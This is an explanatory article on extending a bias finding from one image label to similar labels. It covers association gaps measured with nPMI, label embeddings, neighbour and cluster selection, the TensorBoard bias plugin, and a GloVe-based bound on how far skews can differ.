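# Extending a bias finding from one label to similar labels by clustering label embeddings

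## Labels, skews and embeddings

Photo libraries, image search engines and the datasets behind them organise pictures with labels, which are the names of categories that a dataset uses or a model can assign, such as "boxing" or "nurse". A modern system may have thousands of labels. Auditors who check such a system for bias compare how often each label occurs with different groups of people, such as men and women. When they find a label skewed towards one group, they can check whether the labels closest to it in meaning are skewed the same way. Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022) set out this procedure in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*. They built on a measure of bias that Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) had tried out on a large image collection in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*. Few studies have tested the procedure directly.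 Most of the relevant evidence concerns the assumptions behind it, chiefly that labels with similar meanings are skewed in similar directions.

### Too many labels to check

A large label space is a set of a thousand or more labels that one dataset or model uses. Such sets are fairly recent. PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition benchmark from 2008, had 20 categories. By 2021, Aka and colleagues note, researchers commonly worked with the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 20,000.

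The usual example in this literature is Open Images, a public dataset of about nine million photographs from the image host Flickr. According to the dataset's page, *Overview of Open Images V7*, it has 20,638 labels and 61.4 million human-verified judgments of whether a label applies to an image. That is fewer than seven judgments per image, or about 0.03% of all possible pairs of an image and a label. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Open Images Dataset V4* that checking every image for each of the 19,794 labels in that earlier version would have taken too long, and that no annotator could learn and remember so many categories. They instead had classifiers propose candidate labels, which people confirmed or rejected. Any label that nobody checked for a given image stayed unknown.

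Many established fairness measures are hard to apply to Open Images because they require knowing which labels are correct. Equality of opportunity, for example, takes the images to which a label truly applies and compares how often the model finds the label when the person is a man and when the person is a woman. In Open Images the auditor mostly does not know which images those are, and counting every missing label as a "no" can mislead. Bäuerle and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car that has no "butterfly" label. Nobody has looked for butterflies in it, so an auditor who treats such pictures as free of butterflies could wrongly conclude that butterflies and cars never appear together. The auditor also cannot assume that labels are missing at random. Aka and colleagues point out that crowd workers may systematically omit certain labels, and that another model's predictions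 often determine which labels people get to verify.

They avoided the problem by studying the labels a model assigns without asking whether each one is correct. The auditor runs the model over a collection of images, counts how often each label appears with "man" and with "woman", and compares the counts. But if "boxing" appears mostly with "man", the auditor cannot tell from the counts alone whether the photographs show mostly male boxers or the model misses the female ones.

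The auditor also needs labels for the sensitive attributes of the people in the pictures. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or skin tone, across which an audit compares a label. Open Images already includes "man" and "woman" among its labels, so gender needs no extra labelling. For other datasets, automatic labelling can now supply these labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) attached perceived gender to nearly 200 million detected people in a web-scale dataset. If these labels are wrong, the skews calculated from them will be wrong too, a limitation that Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge.

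Even after counting, twenty thousand results are hard to read. The practitioners Bäuerle and colleagues worked with used spreadsheets with one row per label and one column per group. They sorted the rows by one column and skimmed the raw numbers. They already suspected that related labels, such as the names of certain professions, would skew towards the same skin tones, but sorting by score scatters related labels across the sheet, and they had no good way to investigate this suspicion.

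### Skew and problematic bias

A skew is a label's tendency to occur more with one value of a sensitive attribute than with another, whether or not this is harmful. Some statistical leanings are harmless and even necessary. Bäuerle and colleagues remark that every classifier for trees leans towards green and brown, and that no learning would be possible without such leanings. A skew is a problematic bias only when people judge it to be harmful in the intended use.

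To illustrate the difference, they imagine a model that labels photographs of faces and assigns "high income" more readily to men. A team that wants the model to mirror existing pay differences, perhaps to draw attention to them, might accept the skew. Another team, worried about reinforcing those differences or about its company's reputation, would want to remove it. Both teams have the same scores but want the model for different purposes, and no calculation over the labels can determine those purposes.

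One could object to a label about income even if the model assigns it to men and women equally often, because nobody can see income in a face. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of image-tagging systems, describe a category of audits that look for tags known in advance to be objectionable, including tags for properties that a picture cannot show. Such an audit needs a list of these tags, and they think a complete list is probably impossible to write. Part of the difficulty is that harm can come from the combination of a tag and a picture. When Google Photos applied the tag "gorillas" to a picture of Black people, neither the tag nor the picture would have been objectionable without the other.

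Their wider conclusion applies to any score an auditor might use for skew. They sorted existing measurements into five categories and the harms of image tagging into four types, such as stereotyping, and found that each category of measurement could be used to study all four types of harm. A score therefore does not show which harm its user had in mind, or whether there is one. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) makes the related point that types of harm are theoretical constructs, which researchers can only infer from what they observe. Yet *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, finds that automated audits often equate fairness with equal representation and give no good reason for that target.

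In practice, calculation can shorten the list, and people have to judge what remains. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) show one way to split this work in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, where they compare texts that language models wrote about people with and without disabilities. Their method uses lists from domain experts and people with lived experience to remove expressions that anyone would expect to differ, such as "cane" or "sign language". It then ranks passages by how many skewed expressions they contain, and experts read the top-ranked passages to decide whether they do harm.

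### The association gap and nPMI

To rank thousands of labels by skew, an auditor needs one number for each. Aka and colleagues use the association gap, which is a label's association with one group minus its association with another. For the label "bike", the gap might be its association with "woman" minus its association with "man". A positive gap then means that "bike" leans towards women, and a negative one towards men. With more than two groups, the auditor can compare them pair by pair or compare each group with the average of the others.

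The definition doesn't specify how to measure association. One old measure, from the study of word pairs, is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Let p(x) be the share of images with label x, p(y) the share with label y, and p(x,y) the share with both. If the two labels were independent, they would occur together in a share p(x)p(y) of the images. PMI is the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by this expected share. It is zero when the labels occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often.

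PMI has no fixed upper limit, and rare pairs can reach higher values than common ones. Normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI, which Gerlof Bouma proposed for finding word combinations in text, divides PMI by a quantity that is larger for rarer pairs:

nPMI(x,y) = ln( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) / ( −ln p(x,y) )

The divisor, −log p(x,y), is positive because p(x,y) is smaller than 1. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two labels occur only together, 0 when they occur together as often as expected by chance, and −1 when they never occur together.

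Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 images, of which 100,000 have the label "man", 100,000 have "woman" and 1,000 have "boxing glove". Of the 1,000 boxing-glove images, 400 also have "man" and 50 also have "woman". If the labels were independent, we would expect 100 of the boxing-glove images to have "man" and 100 to have "woman", since each of those labels appears on a tenth of all images.

- For "man", the observed number is four times the expected one. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, and −ln 0.0004 is about 7.824, so the nPMI is about 0.177.
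- For "woman", the observed number is half the expected one. The logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.693, and −ln 0.00005 is about 9.903, so the nPMI is about −0.070.

The association gap for "boxing glove", taken as "man" minus "woman", is 0.177 − (−0.070), or about 0.247, so the label leans towards men. The number means little on its own, and an auditor would mostly use it to compare "boxing glove" with the other labels in the same collection.

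### Different measures, different rankings

The same counts give quite different rankings under other measures. Demographic parity, a well-known fairness measure, is the share of "man" images that have the label minus the share of "woman" images that have it. Bäuerle and colleagues list it among the measures that can't be used when annotation is incomplete, but Aka and colleagues could calculate it because they applied it to labels that a model had assigned, not to verified ones. For "boxing glove" it is 0.004 − 0.0005, or 0.0035.

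The gap in plain PMI uses the same two rates but depends on their ratio, while demographic parity is the difference between them. When the auditor subtracts one PMI value from the other, the label's overall frequency p(y) cancels out, leaving the logarithm of one rate divided by the other. Two more invented labels from the same collection show how much the choice between ratio and difference matters.

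| Label | Images | With "man" | With "woman" | Demographic parity gap | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.308 |
| boxing glove | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 0.0035 | 2.08 | 0.247 |
| mouthguard | 20 | 8 | 1 | 0.00007 | 2.08 | 0.168 |

Under demographic parity, "sport" has by far the largest gap, and the two rarer labels have very small ones. Their rarity limits the gap, so even if all 1,000 boxing-glove images showed men, it would be only 0.01. Under PMI, "mouthguard" and "boxing glove" tie for the largest gap, though the result for "mouthguard" is based on only nine images. The nPMI gaps are similar in size for all three labels, and the gap is smaller for "mouthguard" than for "boxing glove" even though their ratios are the same.

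Aka and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They took the labels that a model had generated for Open Images, calculated the gap between "man" and "woman" for every other label under ten measures, and compared the 100 labels with the largest gaps under each. The top 100 labels under PMI occurred in between 15 and 10,551 images each, while those under demographic parity occurred in between 6,104 and 785,045. The version of nPMI defined above included both rare and common labels, with counts from 34 to 270,748. Under demographic parity, the labels that leaned most towards "woman" included "Happiness" and "Fashion", each with over 100,000 images. Under PMI, they included "Treggings", with 126, and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle, with 140. Under nPMI, they included both "Dido Flip" and "Long Hair", which had 56,832.

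PMI had the same top 100 labels as two close variants, but PMI² and the Sørensen-Dice coefficient shared only 7 of their top 100. PMI² squares the joint probability inside the logarithm, while Sørensen-Dice divides the overlap of two labels by the sum of their frequencies.

PMI's behaviour somewhat surprised the researchers, since in theory its gap does not depend on how common a label is. They attributed this behaviour to noise in small counts. A label with few images can have a very large ratio because only one of its images shows a member of the other group, and such labels then fill up a ranking by ratio. The researchers considered sorting labels into frequency bands and ranking each band separately, but decided against it because an auditor would have to choose a threshold for every band.

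Aka and colleagues concluded that nPMI is the most useful of the measures for this purpose. How far that holds for other data is less certain. Role and Nadif, in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, ranked some 70,000 word pairs from the French Wikipedia and found that nPMI only slightly reduced PMI's bias toward rare pairs. The French words for "song" and "single" occurred together about nine times as often as those for "mushroom" and "basidiomycota", a division of fungi, yet the fungus pair had a slightly higher nPMI, at 0.92 to 0.91. Role and Nadif ranked associations between words, whereas Aka and colleagues ranked differences between two associations, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that an auditor should check the frequencies of the top-ranked labels before assuming that nPMI has balanced rare and common ones.

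A second reason for caution is that Aka and colleagues had no independent record of which labels were truly the most skewed. Their comparison shows that nPMI finds candidates among both rare and common labels, both of which they argue an audit should cover, but not that these candidates are better ones. They left comparison with measures that use complete ground truth to future work.

Researchers have kept using such gaps, in text as well as images. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) subtracts one PMI value from another to measure how much more strongly a word is associated with a stereotype than with its opposite in a language model's training text. Desimone and Alonso Alemany also subtract PMI values, but they pool rare expressions before counting. For example, they count several Spanish phrases that combine the words for "face" and "obstacle" as a single unit.

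The choice of measure also affects which label an auditor starts from when extending a finding to similar labels. This seed label is the first one the auditor found to be skewed, and it comes from the top of a ranking. It would be "Happiness" or "Fashion" under demographic parity and "Treggings" under PMI. In the invented collection above, demographic parity would rank "boxing glove" so far below "sport" that the auditor might never reach it, and so might never think to look into boxing.

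### Embeddings, neighbours and clusters

An association gap doesn't show which labels resemble each other, so the auditor also needs label embeddings. A label embedding is a list of numbers that represents a label, and labels that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Bäuerle and colleagues took their embeddings from GloVe, which derives a word's embedding from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Boxing" and "wrestling" can get similar lists without occurring in the same sentence, because both tend to occur near words like "opponent" and "ring".

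Bäuerle and colleagues illustrated their tool with embeddings of 25 numbers per label, and other embeddings have hundreds. Two numbers are enough to show the principle, because they can be drawn as an arrow on paper. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. If "boxing" is (4, 1) and "wrestling" is (3, 2), the products add up to 14, the lengths are √17 and √13, and the cosine similarity is about 0.94.

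| Label | Invented embedding | Cosine similarity to "boxing" |
|---|---|---|
| boxing glove | (8, 3) | 0.99 |
| wrestling | (3, 2) | 0.94 |
| dance | (2, 5) | 0.59 |
| ballet | (1, 4) | 0.47 |

The arrow for "boxing glove" is about twice as long as the one for "boxing", but only the angle counts.

A label's nearest neighbours are the k labels whose embeddings are most similar to its own, where the auditor chooses k. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of "boxing" are "boxing glove" and "wrestling". With k = 3, they also include "dance", which is not especially close to "boxing", because the search always returns k labels, even when fewer than k are a good match.

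A cluster is a set of labels that an algorithm or a person has grouped together because they are close in the embedding space. Here most people would put "boxing", "boxing glove" and "wrestling" in one cluster and "dance" and "ballet" in another. With thousands of labels, the boundaries between clusters are seldom so obvious, and different algorithms or people may draw them in different places.

An auditor cannot determine a label's skew from its neighbours or its cluster. In this example, "wrestling" is a neighbour of "boxing" regardless of its association gap. A family is a set of labels proposed as both similar in meaning and skewed in the same direction, so the two belong to one only if the gap for "wrestling" also leans towards men. The auditor has to check this against the image counts.

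## How one flagged label is extended to a group

An auditor who finds that "boxing" leans towards men in an image collection can extend the finding to similar labels in seven steps.

1. Calculate the association gap between "man" and "woman" for every label, and keep the image counts behind each gap.
2. Choose a seed label with a large gap and enough images to make the gap believable. Here it is "boxing".
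3. Embed all the labels, using the same model and settings for each.
4. Select candidates, meaning the labels that lie close to "boxing" in the embedding space.
5. Look up each candidate's gap on the same sensitive attribute and in the same direction, "man" minus "woman".
6. Have a person who knows the intended use judge whether the labels belong together and whether their shared skew is a problematic bias.
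7. Record the family, the candidates that turned out not to share the skew, and the settings that produced the list.

Recording the exceptions is useful because, as Bäuerle and colleagues point out, knowing whether a skew is a one-off or part of a pattern can help a team decide how to change its model training or data labeling.

Studies of words in text have used similar steps in different orders. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) first groups the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words by meaning, then searches each group for words close to particular sets of first names. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) instead finds the most skewed words first and clusters only those. A follow-up, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020), selects words by frequency as well as strength of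 skew. Filtering by skew first gives a shorter list, but it drops similar labels that lack the skew, so the auditor has to look up these exceptions separately.

### Selecting the nearest neighbours

This example uses ten invented labels to compare the ways of selecting candidates. Each label has an embedding of two numbers, so the table can give the embedding's direction as a single angle. "Boxing", "boxing glove", "wrestling", "dance" and "ballet" have the same directions as in the earlier example, rounded to whole degrees. A positive gap means the label leans towards men.

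| Label | Direction | Similarity to "boxing" | Association gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxing (seed) | 14° | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| boxing glove | 21° | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| kickboxing | 25° | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| wrestling | 34° | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| judo | 41° | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| karate | 50° | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| gymnastics | 62° | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| dance | 68° | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| ballet | 76° | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| teapot | 130° | −0.44 | −0.02 |

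In nearest-neighbour selection, the auditor can take either the k labels most similar to the seed or every label above a similarity threshold. With k = 3, the candidates for "boxing" are "boxing glove", "kickboxing" and "wrestling". A threshold of 0.9 gives the same three, while 0.6 adds "judo", "karate" and "gymnastics".

The two rules differ most for a label with no similar labels. If the seed were "teapot", the top three would be "ballet", "dance" and "gymnastics", although even the closest, "ballet", has a similarity of only 0.59. A threshold of 0.9 would return nothing, which is the more useful result.

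A sensible threshold is hard to set in advance, however. *DRAGON* (2026), a study of how to classify software projects, reports similarity scores for pairs of real labels. "Debugger" and "debugging" score 0.91, but "front end" and "back end", which name different parts of a program, score 0.76. "Video game development" and "game" score only 0.48. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore group front end with back end but separate the two game labels. An auditor can read the nearest neighbours of a few familiar labels to see where sensible matches end, but the right threshold may differ between parts of the label space.

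The group also depends on the label it starts from. The three labels nearest to "karate" are "judo", "gymnastics" and "wrestling", which leaves out "boxing". Two auditors who start from different fighting labels could therefore record different groups.

### Selecting a cluster

Cluster selection avoids this dependence on the seed because the auditor clusters all the labels first and then takes the cluster that contains the seed. Any other label in that cluster would lead to the same candidates. The results depend instead on the clustering algorithm and its settings.

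The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of clusters. It starts with k points, called centres, and assigns every label to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its labels and repeats both steps until no label changes cluster. Swinger and colleagues used k-means++, a version that spreads out the starting centres, to sort their 30,000 words into 64 clusters. They first scaled each embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings u and v is then 2 − 2cos(u,v), so closer embeddings have higher cosine similarity.

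With k = 2, the best division of the ten labels puts the six fighting labels in one cluster and "gymnastics", "dance", "ballet" and "teapot" in the other. "Teapot" is included because k-means assigns every label to a cluster. With k = 3, "teapot" gets its own cluster, but "karate" also moves from the fighting cluster, which contains "boxing", to the dance cluster. It moves because, without "teapot", the centre of the dance cluster is closer to "karate" than the centre of the fighting cluster is.

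A large label space can yield hundreds of clusters, which the auditor then needs to name. The Reddit study tags each word with a semantic category from an existing system and names each cluster after its most common tag.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each label in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, which produces a tree. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built such trees with average linkage, in which the similarity of two clusters is the average over all pairs with one label from each. The auditor chooses how similar two clusters must be to merge, so the number of clusters need not be fixed in advance. At 0.95, "boxing" shares a cluster only with "boxing glove" and "kickboxing", while "wrestling", "judo" and "karate" form another. At 0.9 these two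 clusters merge, and at 0.75 the dance labels join them. "Teapot" remains on its own at all three thresholds because its average similarity to the other nine labels is barely above zero.

Density-based algorithms look for regions where labels lie close together. The most common one, DBSCAN, takes a radius and a minimum number of labels. A label with at least that many labels within its radius, counting itself, is a core label. DBSCAN links core labels that lie within each other's radius, then adds any other labels within the radius of a core label. It leaves the rest unassigned as noise. With a minimum of three labels and a radius that corresponds to a similarity of 0.98, it finds the six fighting labels and the three dance labels, and leaves out "teapot".

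This procedure can link labels that are not very similar to each other. "Karate" has a similarity of only 0.81 to "boxing" but joins the same cluster through "judo", "wrestling" and "kickboxing". If the auditor relaxes the radius to 0.97, the chain continues from "karate" to "gymnastics", and all nine labels other than "teapot" end up in one cluster.

An auditor can also draw a cluster by hand around a group of points on a two-dimensional map. This requires no settings, and the auditor can leave out any label that fits no group. But two people may draw different lines, because the fighting and dance labels here are 12 degrees apart, while some neighbouring fighting labels are 9 degrees apart. Flattening real embeddings into a map also distorts some of the distances.

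The next table shows the results when the auditor measures the candidates from six of these selections. Here a label shares the skew if its gap is at least 0.05.

| Selection | Candidates that share the skew of "boxing" | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | boxing glove, wrestling | kickboxing |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | boxing glove, wrestling, judo, karate | kickboxing, gymnastics |
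| k-means with two clusters | boxing glove, wrestling, judo, karate | kickboxing |
| k-means with three clusters | boxing glove, wrestling, judo | kickboxing |
| Hierarchical, merging down to 0.95 | boxing glove | kickboxing |
| DBSCAN with a radius of 0.97 | boxing glove, wrestling, judo, karate | kickboxing, gymnastics, dance, ballet |

The family contains two to five labels, counting "boxing", depending on the selection settings. Three quite different selections produce the same family of five because the measurements remove the dance labels that the looser settings let in. But no later step restores "wrestling" once the strictest setting has left it out. This is a reason to select generously, particularly as the auditor has already calculated all the gaps and the extra work is mostly reading. A selection that is too generous, though, will also include labels that lean towards men for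 unrelated reasons. It also makes sense to fix the settings before looking at the candidates' gaps, because an auditor could otherwise keep adjusting them until the family looked tidy.

### Choosing an embedding

What counts as similar depends on how developers trained the embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) concludes for this reason that no single model is best for every use. TensorFlow's tutorial *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard* includes an embedding trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, in which Alfred Hitchcock lies close to "nightmare" and Wes Anderson close to "heart". Both are film directors, but reviewers use different words about them.

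GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding. It is simple to use, but an auditor has to combine the embeddings of "boxing" and "glove" to get one for "boxing glove". GloVe also captures relatedness better than similarity. "Car" and "automobile" are similar, while "car" and "road" are only related. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, compares embeddings with human ratings of word pairs by rank correlation, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. GloVe scores 0.74 on a test of relatedness but 0.37 on SimLex-999, a test of similarity.

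An auditor sometimes wants to group labels that are related but not similar, such as "boxing glove" and "boxing". But "nurse" and "patient" are also related, and there is little reason to expect them to have the same skew.

Newer embedding models accept whole phrases, and most do better on similarity. Ranjan tested seven, including models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba. Given single words, five scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on SimLex-999. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored only 0.29, and Voyage AI's voyage-3 scored −0.07, no better than chance. This is probably because developers train such models mostly on sentences, so a single word is unusual input. Adding a short prompt such as "Represent the semantic concept:" before the word raised voyage-3 to 0.59 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 0.57. Cohere's model had the best result, 0.69.

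This matters for an audit because labels are often single words. A model that works well on documents could return almost random neighbours for "boxing". Ranjan reports the best of several prompts for each model, chosen on the same word pairs used for scoring, so the gain on an auditor's own labels may be smaller. The tests cover only English. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026), a study of how to select image-text models, uses a simple prompt for labels. It puts "Class label:" before each class name, computes the embeddings once and keeps them fixed.

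An auditor of a picture collection might prefer an image-text model such as CLIP, which has a text encoder and an image encoder trained together to give a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. The auditor can embed label names with the text encoder alone. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) does this with CLIP and two language models to find the most and least similar class for each class in an image dataset.

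The image encoder could also supply label embeddings, by averaging the embeddings of pictures with the same label. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the two encoders in 13 image-text models on four image datasets. The image encoders were better at telling classes apart, but the text encoders produced trees closer to human taxonomies. In one tree built from images alone, "bird" and "deer" shared a branch that the method named "avifaunal", meaning related to birds. The text encoder is also better for an audit because averaged image embeddings reflect the people in the pictures, so two labels could be close partly because their pictures mostly show men. The auditor would then find a shared skew that the embeddings had helped to create.

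An auditor can also embed a definition of each label instead of its name. A definition makes clear whether "boxing" means the sport or putting things into boxes. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) uses a language model to write a short definition of each label, along with rules for telling easily confused labels apart. Its description of "Computer Science", for example, mentions algorithms, software and artificial intelligence. The paper uses the definitions to classify texts, but an auditor could also embed them. The auditor should check that they don't mention the sensitive attribute, because a definition of "nurse" that refers to women would move the label's embedding closer to those of other labels associated with women.

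These comparisons give an auditor only indirect guidance, because they test how well embeddings match human ideas of similarity or help with other tasks, not which embedding finds more labels with a shared skew. A current text model with a short prompt or a definition seems a reasonable default, as long as the auditor checks some of the neighbours by hand.

### Using a taxonomy

An auditor can avoid embeddings by using a taxonomy, a hand-built hierarchy of categories. The usual one is WordNet, a large database of English words that places concepts under broader ones, such as "cat" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Starting from "boxing", the auditor can go up to a broader category such as "sport" and take all the labels below it as candidates. Going further up brings in more labels, just as lowering the similarity threshold does.

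The main advantage of using a taxonomy is that the auditor can see why two labels are grouped together and can challenge the grouping. The candidates also do not depend on how often words occur together in text, which may reflect stereotypes. But the auditor has to match each label to an entry in the taxonomy and choose the right sense of any ambiguous word. New or very specific labels may have no entry, in which case they never become candidates, however skewed they are.

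A taxonomy also separates labels that an auditor might want to consider together. "Boxing" is a sport and "boxing glove" is equipment, so they lie on different branches, but an embedding would place them close together. The 2025 study of image classifiers uses embeddings partly to avoid the manual matching that WordNet requires, and partly because they give a continuous similarity score even for distant classes. An auditor with enough time could use both methods and examine the labels that the two methods group differently.

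### The tool and its example

Bäuerle and colleagues built most of these steps into an interactive plugin for TensorBoard, Google's set of web applications for inspecting machine-learning models. Counting how often labels occur together in large collections is too slow to do on demand, so the auditor calculates the nPMI values beforehand and loads them into the plugin.

The auditor first sets a skew filter, for example to show only labels whose nPMI gap between men and women exceeds some value. A plot of all the gaps helps the auditor choose the range, and several filters can be combined. The remaining labels appear in a table, with bars for the nPMI values and dots for the number of images for each label. A small number of images may mean that the collection needs more data or that the model recognises the label poorly.

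To look for groups, the auditor opens a map of the labels that passed the filter. The map is made with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep nearby labels together as it reduces their 25-dimensional GloVe embeddings, or any others the auditor supplies, to two dimensions. Each label is a point whose colour shows the direction of its skew. Behind the points, a heatmap spreads each label's value over the surrounding area, so regions with many similarly skewed labels stand out even where points overlap. For example, when Open Images labels are filtered to those that lean strongly towards men, boxing-related labels form a group on the map.

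The auditor can define a cluster by hand by selecting a region of the map, which limits the table to the labels inside it. The table can also sort labels by their similarity to a chosen label, which gives a nearest-neighbour list with no fixed cut-off. The auditor hides labels that seem harmless, flags those that seem problematic and downloads the flagged ones as a report. The plugin does not show the images, partly to protect sensitive data, so anyone who wants to know why a label is skewed has to look at them elsewhere.

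There is little sign that anyone still maintains the plugin. TensorBoard's release notes up to version 2.16 last mention it under version 2.9, for a fix to overlapping text. Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow* (2025) dates that version to April 2022 and lists 2.20, from July 2025, as the newest. The notes for 2.20, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi tensorboard 2.20.0*, cover compatibility changes and do not mention the plugin. It is also absent from the roughly one hundred reports and code changes from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow/tensorboard issues and pull requests*. The plugin may still work, but an auditor should test it before relying on it.

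Other TensorBoard tools do only part of this work. The Embedding Projector, described in TensorFlow's tutorial, maps embeddings and highlights the neighbours of a chosen word, but the auditor would have to calculate the gaps separately. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) presents a newer plugin that compares a model's performance across groups such as men by day and women by night, but does not group labels by meaning.

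Bäuerle and colleagues illustrate their tool with a fictional developer, Susan, whose model sorts athletes' photographs into albums by sport. She has heard that the model sometimes sorts photographs of Asian athletes less accurately than those of North American athletes. Her test data includes each athlete's ethnic origin, so she calculates nPMI values for five world regions and filters for labels more strongly associated with North America than with Asia. Near the top of the results, she finds two labels related to fighting. She decides that their skew would harm her customers, confirms that it also appears in other versions of the model, and flags both labels.

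Susan suspects that more fighting labels have the same problem. She opens the map, sees that one of her two labels is in a cluster, and selects the whole cluster. She finds that many of its labels lean towards men and flags them all. Her team later discovers that the training data were already skewed and goes back to collecting data.

Susan chose her seed labels because they leaned towards North America over Asia, but she flagged the cluster because it leaned towards men, which is a skew in a different sensitive attribute. Her data record only origin, so it is unclear where the gender values come from. The male skew may well deserve attention, but it does not show that the regional skew extends beyond the first two labels. A label such as "judo" could lean towards both men and Asia. If her team added photographs of women fighters, the number of Asian athletes under these labels might not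 change.

To extend her original finding, Susan would have to look up the gap between North America and Asia for every label in the cluster. She could still investigate the male skew as a separate finding, with its own seed label and list of exceptions.

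## Why similar labels might share a skew

Looking up the neighbours of "boxing" makes sense only if labels that are close in the embedding space tend to have similar skews. This is a smoothness assumption, meaning that the association gap should change only a little over a short distance in the space. If an auditor measures every candidate, the neighbours of a skewed label only need to share its skew more often than randomly chosen labels do, and the auditor loses some time if they don't. An auditor who flags a whole cluster without measuring it depends more heavily on the assumption, because nearly all of the labels must share the skew to avoid false findings.

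The case for the assumption starts from the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg credit this hypothesis to Harris. Embedding methods apply it by turning a word's contexts into a list of numbers, or vector, and those contexts include "man", "woman", "he" and "she". If "boxing" and "wrestling" occur near mostly the same words in similar proportions, they should also occur near "man" and "woman" in similar proportions.

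This is plausible, but it need not be true of every pair of labels. Gendered words are a small part of a label's context, so "nurse" and "surgeon" can both appear near "hospital", "patient" and "ward" but differ in how often they appear near "she". Levy and Goldberg also say they knew of no formal proof that word2vec, a widely used embedding method, gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts, though they expected that it does.

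### From word counts to a bound

For GloVe, the method behind the embeddings in the TensorBoard plugin, one can work out how far closeness limits a difference in skew. As Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explain, the method first counts how often each word occurs near each other word, usually within ten words on either side. Each word then gets two vectors, v for its role as a word and c for its role as a context of other words, and a constant for each role. Training adjusts all of these so that, for a label L and a context word k,

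v(L) · c(k) + b(L) + b′(k) ≈ ln X(L,k)

Here X(L,k) is the co-occurrence count, b and b′ are the constants, and the dot stands for the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Writing this once for "man" and once for "woman" and subtracting removes b(L):

v(L) · (c(man) − c(woman)) + b′(man) − b′(woman) ≈ ln X(L,man) − ln X(L,woman)

The right-hand side differs from the label's PMI gap only by the logarithm of how much more common "man" is than "woman" as a context, which is the same for every label. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, calculated a PMI gap of 1.32 (women minus men) for "nurse" in Wikipedia. This means "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to occur near female words as near male ones.

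Subtracting the equations for two labels removes the remaining constants:

gap(1) − gap(2) ≈ (v(1) − v(2)) · (c(man) − c(woman))

This helps because, as *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) points out, GloVe learns the constants during training, which makes a single word's gender association harder to interpret. The dot product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths, so the two PMI gaps differ by at most the distance between the labels times the distance between the context vectors for "man" and "woman". As far as the approximation holds, labels that are close enough must have similar gaps in the text that GloVe learned from.

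The same bound applies to word2vec. Levy and Goldberg showed that, if its vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals their PMI minus a constant, and the constant again cancels. The derivation doesn't apply to the newer models that embed whole phrases, because they don't fit a table of word counts.

### How weak the bound is

If both label vectors and the gender direction, c(man) − c(woman), have length 1, the largest possible difference between the two gaps is the distance between the labels, √(2 − 2cos).

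| Cosine similarity | Largest possible difference in gap | Typical difference along a random direction, 300 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.018 |
| 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

If two labels have a similarity of 0.8, which most people would call close, one could still occur equally often with men and women while the other occurs almost twice as often with men. The logarithms of their ratios can differ by 0.63, which is a factor of 1.9. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, or about 10% in the ratio, the auditor would need a similarity of 0.995. In the study of software labels, even "debugger" and "debugging" had a similarity of only 0.91.

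The last column is more encouraging. A vector of length 0.63 in 300 dimensions has, on average, 1/300 of its squared length along any one direction, so its typical extent along a random direction is 0.63/√300, or about 0.04. With the 25 dimensions in the plugin's example, it is about 0.13.

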